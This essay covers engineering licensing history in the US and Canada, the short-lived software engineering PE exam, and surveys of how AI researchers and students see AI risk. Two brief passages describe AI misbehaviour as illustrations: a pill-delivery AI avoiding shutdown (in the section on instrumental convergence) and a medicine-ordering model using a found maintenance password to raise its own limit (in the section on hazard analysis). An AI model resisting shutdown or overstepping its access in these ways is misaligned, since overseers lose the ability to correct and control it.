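Clarence Johnston became state engineer of Wyoming in 1903. Anyone who wanted state water for irrigation had to apply with a map of the streams, canals and reservoirs, and lawyers and notaries were drawing many of these maps, often inaccurately. Johnston and several colleagues wrote a bill that required people who called themselves engineers or surveyors to register with a state board. Wyoming passed it in 1907, and it was the country's first such law for engineers. McGuirt (2007), in *The Professional Engineering Century*, quotes a letter in which Johnston described "a most astonishing change" in the maps within a few months.

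*Catalysts for Regulation and Licensure in Engineering in the United States* (Luna, 2020) instead attributes the law to a large number of poor mining permits. Water is the more likely cause, since Johnston's office supervised the state's water supply. The Wyoming archives hold about 400 *License Applications, 1907-1917*, many with test scores, so the early board did test applicants. It was trying to get accurate paperwork, and no disaster had prompted the law.

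### Which laws did disasters cause?

Texas is the best-known case of a disaster leading to a licensing law. On March 18, 1937, a gas explosion at a school in New London killed nearly 300 students and teachers. The state's licensing act became law ten weeks later, on May 28. SNAC's *Texas. Board of Professional Engineers*, an archival catalogue entry, describes how people blamed the leak on poor engineering and pressed for engineers to be registered.

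Texas engineers already wanted such a law, however. They had founded the Texas Society of Professional Engineers in May 1936, and the society's own history links its founding to a campaign for a licensing bill. Luna reports that 40 states had laws covering some or all engineers by the time of the explosion. Texas would probably have passed one anyway. Luna adds that other states sometimes debated their bills for more than four years, so the explosion may mainly have made the Texas law pass sooner.

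California's St. Francis Dam collapsed in March 1928, killing hundreds of people, and the state began licensing civil engineers the following year. But *Registration of Engineers in California* (Webster, 1947) reports that the legislature had already passed a registration act in 1925, which the governor never signed because of a clerical error.

Webster opens his article with another disaster, a factory explosion in Los Angeles that killed 15 people on February 20, 1947. Workers had mishandled chemicals under a man who had posed as a chemical engineer. That July, California extended its licensing law to chemical engineers and several other branches of engineering. But the explosion can't have prompted the bill, because Webster says legislators had introduced it on February 3.

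In each of these cases, engineers were seeking a law before the disaster, and public safety was only one of their motives. David Steinman, the bridge builder who founded the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), argued that registration laws were "also necessary for the protection of the good name of the profession".

### Canada's iron ring

Canadian engineering graduates can take part in a private ceremony in which they promise not to pass "Bad Workmanship or Faulty Material". They receive a ring to wear on the little finger of their working hand, but it is not a licence or even proof of a degree. Herbert Haultain, an engineering professor at the University of Toronto, proposed the ceremony in 1922. Rudyard Kipling wrote the text, and the first engineers took the pledge in 1925.

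Patients at a veterans' hospital in Toronto made the first iron rings, as The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Iron Ring* explains. Contrary to a popular story, the rings did not come from the wreckage of the Quebec Bridge, which collapsed during construction in August 1907 and killed 75 workers.

It is less clear whether the collapse inspired the ceremony. *A Brief History of the Calling of An Engineer*, by the corporation that runs the ceremony, traces it to the bridge. *History of the Ceremony*, by Camp 13, one of the corporation's local branches, instead credits a speech in which Haultain urged engineers to develop a "tribal spirit", and does not mention the bridge as a motive. Haultain spoke 15 years after the collapse, and neither account quotes him about it. He surely knew about the bridge, but these accounts are better evidence that he wanted fellowship among engineers than that he was responding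 to a particular accident.

There is even less evidence about the pledge's effects. In *The secrets of engineering's strange and mysterious initiation ritual*, by the journalist Bateman, an engineer who took the pledge in 2012 calls it "just something quirky" and credits other things learned at university for a sense of responsibility. This is one anonymous person out of more than half a million who have taken the pledge, but the account fits the American survey in which training in engineering classes seemed to matter most.

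### From a degree to a licence

*Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (Knight and Leveson, 2002) describes the usual route to becoming a licensed professional engineer (PE). A student earns a four-year degree accredited by ABET and, usually in the final year, takes an exam on the fundamentals of engineering. After four years of acceptable experience, the candidate takes a second exam, on professional practice, and supplies recommendations from licensed engineers. Details vary between states.

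The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), an association of the state boards, writes the examinations. Nogle (2025), in *Engineering Forum*, lists seven versions of the first engineering examination and 30 of the second, covering 16 disciplines. NCEES gave 93,869 examinations in 2024–25, including those for surveyors (NCEES, 2026).

The degree requirement gives universities a reason to seek accreditation even if few of their students want a licence, because getting one is much harder for anyone who graduates from an unaccredited department. Two Rice University professors complained in *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing* (2002) that, in their experience, accreditation pushed departments to require more and more engineering hours, which left many graduates with too little grasp of social and ethical issues. If they were right, licensing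 could crowd out some of the teaching that prepares engineers for their duty to the public. ABET was already revising its approach at the time, so the complaint may no longer hold.

The first examination has traditionally tested mostly technical knowledge. In 2001, the general half that every candidate took covered subjects such as chemistry, fluid mechanics, electrical circuits and thermodynamics. Collins, a member of the licensure committee of IEEE-USA, an engineering society, describes the second examination for computer engineers as focused on safety and competence. But in his list of its topics, safety shares a heading with security and privacy under computer networks. Most of the other topics, such as operating systems, error detection and processor design, help an engineer build a reliable computer, though a reliable system can still be unsafe, as the pill dispenser's double dose showed.

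The format also limits what the examinations can test. Knight and Leveson report that NCEES switched to multiple-choice questions after candidates brought legal challenges over subjective marking. Every question needs one answer that is demonstrably right. An examiner could ask at what pressure a reactor's relief disc should open, but would struggle to find out whether a candidate would think to test T2 Laboratories' mixture above 193°C. Finding an unexpected hazard is an open-ended task, and any list of possible answers reveals part of what the candidate should find.

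The four years of experience could make up for this, but what candidates learn depends on whom they work for. They may spend that time with a careful senior colleague or with people who hide gaps in the safety paperwork.

Some states used to rely far more on experience. Before September 1992, the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors required no examinations and judged applicants on education and experience.

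### Why most engineers don't need one

Nearly every state exempts federal employees and engineers employed by a company from licensing. A licence is generally compulsory for people who sell engineering services directly to the public or authorise designs that need a state agency's approval, such as roads and buildings. Only the person who authorises the design must have a licence, however many others worked on it. For example, the consultant who approves the structure of a new hospital needs one, but the people who design its pill dispensers probably don't.

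Texas introduced its exemption in 1965. The Texas board's history says industry had sought it because companies considered the licence requirement unnecessarily restrictive.

According to NSPE's *Professional Regulation*, the United States has more than 500,000 licensed engineers, about 28 per cent of the 1.8 million engineers who work there. In 2001 about 40 per cent of civil engineers had a licence, but only about 10 per cent of electrical engineers did.

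The Rice professors defend the exemption. They argue that a small town hiring an engineer to design a bridge may not be able to judge his competence, so it benefits from a licence as evidence of it, while a large company can tell "professionals and charlatans" apart by itself. This is a good argument about protecting the buyer. It is weaker for the public, because people injured by a product, such as a patient whose pill dispenser was badly programmed, often had no say in who designed it.

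NSPE argues that exemptions hinder stronger public protection. It represents licensed engineers, who would gain influence if more jobs required a licence, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. Companies already face lawsuits over dangerous products, and some industries, such as aviation and medical devices, have regulators, so the case for licensing depends on how much a licence would add to those checks.

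### Texas and the computing societies

Texas has reserved the title "engineer" for licence holders since 1937, which made the title "software engineer" awkward to use there. In June 1998 its licensing board voted to license software engineers. Bagert (2002), who sat on the committee that advised the board, explains in *Texas Licensing of Software Engineers* that applicants with at least 12 or 16 years of experience, depending on their degree, could skip both examinations, but they needed more endorsements from licensed engineers and faced closer scrutiny. Others had to take an examination in another branch of engineering, since none existed for software. By May 2002, Texas had 44 licensed software engineers.

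The Texas board had asked two large computing societies, ACM and the IEEE Computer Society, for help with an examination. The two societies already ran a joint committee to develop software engineering as a profession. In May 1999, ACM's council called licensing premature and said it would not solve the problems of software quality. In June 2000, ACM left the joint committee, which it believed had become too closely tied to licensing.

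Knight and Leveson chaired an ACM task force on licensing and safety-critical software, which unanimously concluded that a PE licence would be impractical for software engineers and would not protect the public. Leveson later co-wrote the STPA handbook, so her opposition to licensing did not come from indifference to safety.

Some of its reasons concerned the examinations. Computing students would have to study fluid mechanics when they could be studying software. A test revised every three years would usually be out of date. There was also no agreed body of knowledge about safety-critical software on which to base a test. An IEEE committee was trying to define what every software engineer should know, but it had explicitly left out the special techniques that such software requires.

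Even with a perfect examination, licensing would miss nearly everyone who writes safety-critical software, because they work for companies or the government and would be exempt. Most states also issue licences that read "Professional Engineer" without naming a specialism, and leave holders to judge which work they are competent to do. A state can punish a bridge engineer for approving heart monitor software without understanding it, but usually only after the approval has been given.

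The task force also worried about lawsuits. American courts had refused to hear malpractice claims against programmers because software engineering was not a licensed profession. With a licence, programmers would need expensive insurance, and juries and insurers might decide what counts as good practice. A supporter of licensing could see liability as a benefit, because someone who can be sued for careless work has a reason to take more care. The worry is also hard to reconcile with the objection about exemptions, since few programmers would face the new lawsuits if almost nobody needed a licence.

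### An examination with 15 new candidates

Unlike ACM, the IEEE Computer Society joined NSPE, IEEE-USA and the Texas board in 2007 in promoting a software licence to other states. Ten state boards wrote letters supporting an examination. NSPE cited an IEEE Computer Society survey in which nearly 63 per cent of software engineers agreed that they should be licensed if their work affects public health, safety or welfare.

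In *Safe and Secure Software Systems and the Role Professional Licensure*, Laplante (2011), who chaired the committee developing the examination, told a story about a vending machine that sells hot pizza. A young entrepreneur with no formal education writes the software in a basement, and a company buys the prototype and its code. A software error makes the machine explode, badly burning two people. Laplante asked whether anyone could have reduced the risk.

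A licensed engineer might have caught the error, but under the usual rules nobody in the story would have needed a licence. The entrepreneur was selling a product rather than engineering services, and the company's staff would have been exempt.

NCEES first offered the software engineering PE exam in 2013. NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) compares first-time candidates for exams held once a year, using a figure from April 2017 for software.

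| Examination | First-time candidates |
|---|---|
| Chemical | 317 |
| Architectural | 90 |
| Industrial and systems | 65 |
| Naval architecture and marine | 55 |
| Agricultural and biological | 37 |
| Software | 15 |

NCEES reviews any examination that has fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two sittings in a row. According to NCEES, the software examination had run five times by early 2018, with 81 candidates in total, and only 19 people had registered for the next sitting. Its directors voted to end the examination after April 2019. Software engineers had agreed with licensing in a survey, but getting a licence meant months of study, and very few chose to do it.

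### No settled knowledge, or no reason to take it?

Knight and Leveson had argued beforehand that software engineering lacked a stable body of knowledge to test, which may explain the failure. However, committees did write an exam based on a survey of practitioners, and it ran every year. That doesn't prove the questions were good, but a candidate deciding whether to take the exam would probably care more about whether it led to a job.

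The other explanation is that employers had no reason to ask for the licence. Tim Miller, the director of examination services at NCEES, told NSPE that people with software degrees often didn't even take the first examination, and that candidates are hard to attract "if the boards aren't regulating" the profession. Earlier, in the four years after Texas began licensing software engineers, no student asked the Rice professors about it, and graduates working at Texas software companies reported that licensing was "basically invisible" there. The professors made one change because of the law, renaming their software engineering course "software construction".

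Other discontinued examinations also support this explanation. Miller mentioned that NCEES had previously dropped its examinations for aeronautical, manufacturing and ceramics engineers. Aerospace engineers have well-established methods, including for hazard analysis, so a field can lose its examination even when it has plenty of settled knowledge to test. Like programmers, most aerospace engineers work for companies or the government.

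The two explanations are connected, though. A legislature would have difficulty justifying a compulsory licence for medical software without agreement on what the holder should be able to do, and few people would apply for a licence that wasn't compulsory. Software engineers who want a licence today can still take the computer engineering examination, which Collins recommends to those who can pass the fundamentals examination.

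### Does licensing make anyone safer?

Neither side in the software dispute based its case on accident figures. Knight and Leveson reasoned from how licensing works. NSPE quoted the president of a software company, herself a licensed engineer, who said licensed engineers understood the principles of design better than programmers did. Johnston's letter from Wyoming describes a real change after a licensing law, but he had written the law himself, and the better maps he reported don't show that fewer people died. The Rice professors saw "practically no effect" in Texas after four years, but the state had only 44 licensed software engineers, too few to expect much effect.

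The Quebec Bridge collapse is a useful case for judging what a licence could prevent. Theodore Cooper, the consulting engineer, was among the most respected bridge designers of his time and would have passed any examination. As Lam recounts in *On Cold Iron by Dan Levert* (2024), a review of a book about the disaster, nobody independently checked Cooper's design. When a colleague discussed a proposed change with him, Cooper replied, "There is nobody competent to criticize us." Nobody tested the lower compression members, the parts that failed, until after the collapse.

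Shortly before the bridge fell, people on the site noticed those members bending more than they should. An inspector travelled to New York to consult Cooper, who wired instructions to add no more load, but nobody at the site office read them in time. An independent check of the design, or an experienced engineer on site with clear authority to stop the job, might have saved the workers. Licensing can support both by requiring a qualified person to approve the design and giving that person something to lose. But even these safeguards can fail. Arthur Birks, the engineer supervising construction, persuaded himself that the bends had been there all along, and he was on the bridge when it collapsed.

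Measuring the effect of licensing on accidents would be difficult but possible. States passed their laws between 1907 and 1947, so a researcher could compare the change in structural failures after each law with the change over the same years in states that had not yet passed one. States that acted after a disaster would need separate treatment. Texas would look safer after 1937 even if its law had done nothing, because another accident as bad as New London was unlikely.

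A narrower study could test the examinations alone by comparing how often the Texas board disciplined engineers licensed shortly before and shortly after 1992, when it began requiring the examinations. But the legislature had given five years' notice, so weaker candidates had time to apply before the deadline. If they did, the examinations would look more effective than they were.

### Could an engineer sign off an AI system?

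In June 2026, the licensing boards' magazine, NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026), listed "An AI framework for licensure" among the issue's highlights. A legislature could use licensing to control AI systems by requiring everyone who develops them to be licensed, or by requiring a licensed engineer to approve each system before release.

Licensing every developer would first require deciding who counts as one. Knight and Leveson raised this problem for ordinary software, asking whether someone who uses a spreadsheet or designs a web page is practising software engineering. For AI, the law might have to cover the researcher who trains a model, the contractor who writes its test questions and the nurse who writes instructions for a hospital chatbot. One examination probably wouldn't suit all of them.

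Requiring a licensed engineer to approve AI systems is closer to how states already treat buildings, where one named person is responsible for the work of many. An engineer who could lose her licence would have a reason to refuse to approve a dangerous system, and she could cite her legal duty if her manager objected. But AI developers mostly work for companies, so the legislature would have to remove their exemption from licensing.

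She would also need a standard to judge the system against. A structural engineer can check a beam against the loads in a building code, but no comparable table exists for a model that answers questions on any subject. An examination would also be hard to keep current. NCEES surveys nuclear engineers every six to eight years to update their examination, according to Nuclear News' *Engineers called to take NCEES survey* (2026), and questions about AI written on that schedule would soon be obsolete.

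Approval looks most workable where a model becomes part of something that already needs an engineer's signature. Suppose a town wants a model to control the chlorine in its drinking water. The engineer who approves the treatment plant can require a pump that is physically unable to deliver a harmful dose, and check that it works, so she doesn't have to predict everything the model might do.

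## Does early training shape how AI practitioners see AI risk?

AI practitioners, the people who research, build or deploy AI systems professionally, rarely need a licence. They learn about hazards through their education, their jobs or their own reading. For early training to shape how they see AI risk, it must teach safety concepts that they still remember when they start working on AI. Those concepts must then change how much they worry or what they worry about, and that worry must affect what they do.

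A chemical engineer who learned HAZOP at university might now build software that lets a model order medicines for a hospital. Remembering the guide word "more", she might realise that the model could order ten times the right amount and set a limit it can't exceed. To attribute that limit to her degree, a researcher would need evidence that she learned the guide word there, that it led her to spot the risk, and that she set the limit as a result.

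There is some evidence that AI practitioners who know more safety concepts are more concerned about AI. There is much less evidence on where they learned those concepts, and most of what researchers know about conduct is self-reported. The main surveys of practitioners don't connect respondents' views on risk with what they learned as students.

### What 111 AI experts knew

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about 10 per cent responded.

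Of those who answered, 78 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

Field also asked how well people knew several ideas from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal is. An AI system with the goal of delivering every patient's pills on time would have a reason to avoid being switched off, even if nobody had programmed it to value its own survival, because it can't deliver pills while it is off.

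In the detailed results, 21 per cent of the experts knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had never heard of it or knew only the name, which leaves about 16 per cent who knew a little. The abstract instead describes the 21 per cent as the share who had heard of it.

The least concerned experts tended to be the least familiar with AI safety ideas such as instrumental convergence. Field calls this correlation strong and suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking catastrophic risks are overstated was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers.

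Some of the unfamiliarity may be a matter of vocabulary. Many experts also didn't know terms from machine learning itself. For example, 43 per cent had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, the principle of choosing the model with the smallest average error on its training data. People can hold an idea without knowing its name. About half of the experts agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, more than twice the share who knew the term "instrumental convergence" well.

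### Why this doesn't show that teaching raises concern

Field's survey can't show whether people learned terms such as instrumental convergence before or after they became concerned about AI, because Field recorded their current work and years of experience but not where they had learned the terms. Someone who starts worrying after talking to a friend, for example, may then read about AI and come across instrumental convergence.

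A few safety researchers in the sample could also account for part of the pattern. Most of them came through the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, which supported the survey. They know the terms from their work, which they probably chose because they were already worried about AI risk.

This could also affect another result. Among people who knew the term "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI systems as they become more capable than humans, 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 per cent of everyone else. Suppose that 26 people knew the term and four of them agreed. If seven of the 26 were safety researchers, none of whom agreed, the share among the other 19 would be 21 per cent. The gap would still be large, but it would shrink from 26 to 20 percentage points.

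Field also ran a small experiment, which is a better test of cause and effect. Each participant read one of four randomly assigned passages. Three were warnings by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a WIRED news article about AI that didn't mention catastrophe. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance.

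Only 87 people got that far in the survey, or about 22 for each passage. Comparing two groups of that size would reliably detect only a large difference, of roughly 0.85 standard deviations. The experiment suggests that a five-minute reading won't greatly change an expert's opinion, but it provides no evidence about how a semester of hazard analysis would affect a 20-year-old.

People who seek out such material are often worried already. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports polls taken before and after a Harvard event on existential risk, the danger that AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Before the event, the 89 people who completed both polls put the risk at 50.5 per cent on average, and 93 per cent agreed that it should be a global priority. Afterwards 96 per cent agreed, and the share who agreed strongly had risen from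 73 to 85 per cent. The event seems to have strengthened a view that nearly all of them already held. AI safety courses also attract people who are often worried already, which makes it hard for organisers to measure the courses' effect on concern.

### Three per cent or 78 per cent

Researchers at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes the answers to an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Of 3,718 answers, 3.4 per cent mentioned existential risk. More mentioned malicious use (10.6 per cent), other misuse (9.9 per cent), misinformation (8.8 per cent) and jobs (7.1 per cent).

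Karanam concludes that most AI researchers are not preoccupied with extinction. That is a fair reading of the answers, but they don't show that researchers consider extinction unlikely. Someone who sees a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe may still answer "misinformation" because she encounters it every day.

The last row of this table comes from a survey of conference authors by the research group AI Impacts, which Field cites.

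| Survey | Question or statement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UCL | What worries you most about AI? | 3.4% mentioned existential risk |
| Field | Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% agreed |
| Field | Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 78% agreed |
| AI Impacts | How likely is a catastrophic outcome? | About 40% said more than 10% |

The same person could, without contradiction, be among the roughly 3,592 who didn't mention existential risk in the UCL survey, the 78 per cent in Field's, and the 40 per cent in the AI Impacts survey.

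The UCL result also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, and disempowerment were separate categories. Together they account for at most about 10 per cent of answers, or less if some answers fell into more than one. The team put the answer "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety" in another category, "safety". Karanam did most of the sorting by hand and acknowledges that it involved subjective judgement. But even on a generous count, worries about advanced AI were much less common than worries about how people use AI, which appeared in nearly a quarter of answers.

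Statements that people can agree or disagree with have the opposite weakness, because they make it easy to express concern. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, found that a strong majority of 524 machine learning researchers wanted AI safety research to be a priority. One may have been thinking of a car that fails to recognise a pedestrian, and another of a system that resists being switched off. Field's participants had also just rated their familiarity with terms such as "the AI alignment problem", which may have brought such risks to mind before they gave their opinions. A survey that asked an open question before presenting specific statements would show both what people think of first and what they believe when prompted.

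### Naming a risk and noticing it in a product

The wording matters for students too. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, surveyed 139 people, mostly graduate students in computer science or data science at a private US university. Respondents rated their concern about 12 named risks, such as bias, job losses and autonomous weapons, and then rated how risky ten uses of AI seemed, without being told what the risks were.

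Privacy and data security scored 3.98 out of 5 when named as a risk, but the example the researchers chose to represent it, a smart-home assistant that learns its users' habits, scored 3.14. The table shows the average scores for each group of students, and the first column of scores is calculated from the published ratings.

| Field of study | Students | Concern about named risks | Risk seen in uses of AI |
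|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 48 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| Data science or analytics | 68 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Other subjects | 23 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

Computing and data students were more concerned than other students about named risks, but they didn't see more risk in actual uses of AI and were more willing to adopt those uses. Yu and colleagues call this "risk underappreciation" and suggest that familiarity with AI makes students overconfident. If so, students may learn the terms for AI risks in a computing degree without becoming more cautious about a particular product. This would fit the Edinburgh study, in which most computing students planned an app without mentioning security or privacy.

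A student can be very worried about privacy in general and still reasonably decide that one home assistant poses a moderate risk. The study can't show that the students underestimated any risk, because it has no expert ratings to compare with their answers. The group from other subjects was also small and was recruited by participants who passed the survey on to people they knew.

The survey does offer some evidence that concern about risk is related to conduct. The students were least willing to adopt the use they considered riskiest, autonomous drones that respond to threats. But they were describing what they would do as users, which doesn't show how they would act as developers. A developer who worries about a drone might refuse to work on it, add a safeguard, or finish it without raising the concern.

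### Worried students, self-taught practitioners

Erin Cech, who co-wrote *Learning to prioritize the public good*, also worked on interviews with 62 master's students in electrical and computer engineering at a large public university. Most were deeply concerned about AI's ethical and public welfare issues, and most felt unprepared to deal with them at work. They talked about privacy, biased algorithms, false images, military uses and energy consumption, mostly harms AI was already causing or could soon cause.

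When the interviewers asked students whether they felt equipped to respond to an unethical situation, many said no. An article about the interviews, republished by Stuff, quotes one student's reply: "Do YOU know who I'm supposed to go to?" This student is already concerned. A hazard analysis course might help her describe what could go wrong, but she would also need to know who at the company could stop it.

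Many students reported that their courses left out the ethics of AI or treated it as less important than technical knowledge. Their concern therefore probably came from somewhere other than their early training, such as the news or their own use of AI. The interviewers also asked directly about the dangers of AI, so a student who rarely thinks about them could still express worry. About a third of the students were apathetic about ethics training, and one called it "just a box to check off".

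People who already work on responsible AI, meaning efforts to make AI products fair, safe and accountable, describe a similar education. For *Learning about Responsible AI On-The-Job*, Madaio, Kapania and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 practitioners at four technology companies and 24 people who had developed training for practitioners. Most had learned about responsible AI at work. Some had to complete company training, but many taught themselves from books, research papers, online courses and social media.

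Few of the practitioners had learned about ethics in computer science courses, either because their courses didn't cover it or because they had studied something else. Several drew on earlier education in fields such as design, philosophy of technology or medical ethics, or on earlier jobs, including one that involved data privacy in city government. This is a small piece of evidence that early training can carry over into AI work, though these practitioners mostly carried over ethics rather than hazard analysis.

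Learning this way has gaps. One manager relied on people they followed on Twitter, where the most widely shared material isn't necessarily what a product team most needs to know. Newcomers may also not know what terms to search for. Someone who types "fairness" into a company's internal search could miss material filed under "responsible AI", and would have little reason to try "hazard analysis" if they had never seen the term. Participants also criticised much of the available material for focusing on calculations, toolkits and company procedures instead of how a system affects people.

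Madaio and colleagues recruited practitioners who had already worked on responsible AI. This excluded people who took an ethics course but never worked on the subject afterwards, as well as people with no interest in it. Engineers in other fields also tend to credit their jobs more than their courses, even though the best national survey found a stronger link with teaching in engineering classes.

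### Surveys that ask about education

A few surveys have recorded what AI experts studied. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a reposted version of an older expert survey, asked 170 people for their main academic discipline. The answers included 107 in computer science, 20 in philosophy and only six in other branches of engineering. Six people are too few to support a conclusion about how engineering training affects views of AI risk. A person's current discipline may also differ from the subject of their first degree.

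Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer (2025), in *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI*, surveyed 414 people in 43 countries, including developers, testers and managers. They asked about education, but their main findings compare people by role, region, employer and gender. Managers and others in oversight roles were generally more familiar with ethical principles for AI, and software testers less so.

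Neither survey establishes whether people who have done a HAZOP see AI differently from those who haven't. Researchers could find out by adding three questions to an existing survey: what respondents studied, when they graduated, and whether they had ever carried out a formal hazard analysis. They could then compare people with similar jobs at the same company. It would also help to know whether respondents' hazard analysis course was compulsory.

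### Would hazard analysis work on AI?

Even a perfect survey might not find that training in hazard analysis raises concern about AI, because safety specialists disagree about how well their methods apply to it.

In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues argue for trying two safety engineering methods, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and system theoretic process analysis (STPA), on machine learning. They interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies about how they manage the social and ethical risks of machine learning, such as a system that treats some groups unfairly. They then introduced both methods and asked for first reactions. The researchers concluded that the methods could provide a useful structure, but that companies would struggle to fit them into a fast-moving industry.

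These reactions came from people whose job is to manage ethical risks, and only two of the 30 were engineers. The interviews show that the methods appeal to such people, but not that the methods find hazards other approaches miss. Adapting the methods for AI can also introduce errors. Rismani and colleagues' summary of FMEA gives the highest detection score to the failures a team is most likely to detect, which reverses the usual scale. A team that followed it literally would give the most obvious faults too high a priority.

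They cite an earlier, less optimistic study by Martelaro and colleagues, who interviewed eight people and concluded that existing hazard analysis tools can't readily support machine learning. Martelaro's team still thought that practitioners needed some framework of this kind.

One objection is that engineers list failures largely from experience. They know how a valve can fail because many valves have failed. *Is the Rush to Machine Learning Jeopardizing Safety?* (Askarpour, Wassyng and colleagues, 2021) adds that safety standards for cars and robots fit machine learning poorly, because nobody designs a trained model from a list of requirements that an inspector can trace to the finished product. More capable systems make the difficulty worse, since a new model may do things that no earlier model could. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) gives "emergent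 complexity at each new level of AI capability" as a reason it is hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

The objection is stronger against FMEA than against STPA, which can identify hazards even when no component fails. An STPA of the model that orders medicines could still miss a command that isn't on the control diagram, for instance if the model found a maintenance password and used it to raise its own limit. But the analyst can guard against some of this by keeping the password out of the model's reach, since it is often easier to restrict what a system can do than to predict what it will try.

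Training in these methods could therefore push people's views in different directions. An engineer used to seeing evidence that an aircraft is safe might be alarmed to learn that nobody can produce such evidence for a powerful AI model. Another who has relied on emergency stops for a whole career might assume that AI will always have one that works. In Field's survey, 35 per cent of respondents agreed that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly.

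A third engineer might worry as much as before, but about something else. One of Field's respondents didn't believe neural networks could ever produce human-level general intelligence, yet worried about people using them where they don't belong, such as in direct control of a vehicle. Field's survey doesn't record whether this person had safety training, but one might expect such an answer from someone who had. This person would appear complacent on a scale that measures only concern about catastrophe.

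### Jobs, generations and the news

People's current work may explain their views on AI risk better than their education does. Respondents to Field's survey rated, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The safety researchers probably chose their jobs because they were worried, and they now work with colleagues who agree. But working in industry rather than academia doesn't seem to make much difference by itself. The gap between the two groups in Field's survey was small, and about the same share of each mentioned existential risk in the UCL survey.

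Age also makes the effect of training hard to isolate. Someone who graduated in 2010 could not have studied today's language models, while a recent graduate may have used one for every assignment. If younger practitioners were more worried about AI, the reason could be a better course, more experience with AI as a student, or more years ahead of them in which things could go wrong.

Events can change everybody's views at once. Field notes that the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 significantly changed how experts saw progress towards human-level AI, and warns that results only a few years old may no longer hold. Rismani and colleagues finished their interviews in August 2022, three months before the release. If researchers surveyed one group of graduates before such an event and another after it, they could easily mistake the effect of the news for that of a new curriculum.

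### Learning to write a safety case

AI companies have begun to give some of their staff practice in safety thinking. OpenAI's September guidelines call for structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which its most advanced models learn by trial and error. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument about the risks, backed by evidence. According to 卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, another team member then looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissent report, and the people running the training have to respond. Each of the senior leaders who review the case can veto the run. By November, the company had introduced safety cases and required reviews before a model moved from research to use by staff and then to release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

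Writing a dissent report is good practice for anyone who has never done a hazard analysis, because the task is to find what a colleague has missed. That practice will also make the influence of early training harder to detect. If an engineer who studied HAZOP and one who studied only programming both spend a year writing safety cases, they may end up with similar views, even if they started with different ones. OpenAI's guidelines make safety part of performance reviews for the leaders responsible for training runs, which gives those leaders a reason to sound concerned whatever they think. The best time to ask new employees what they learned at university and how they see AI risk would be in their first week.
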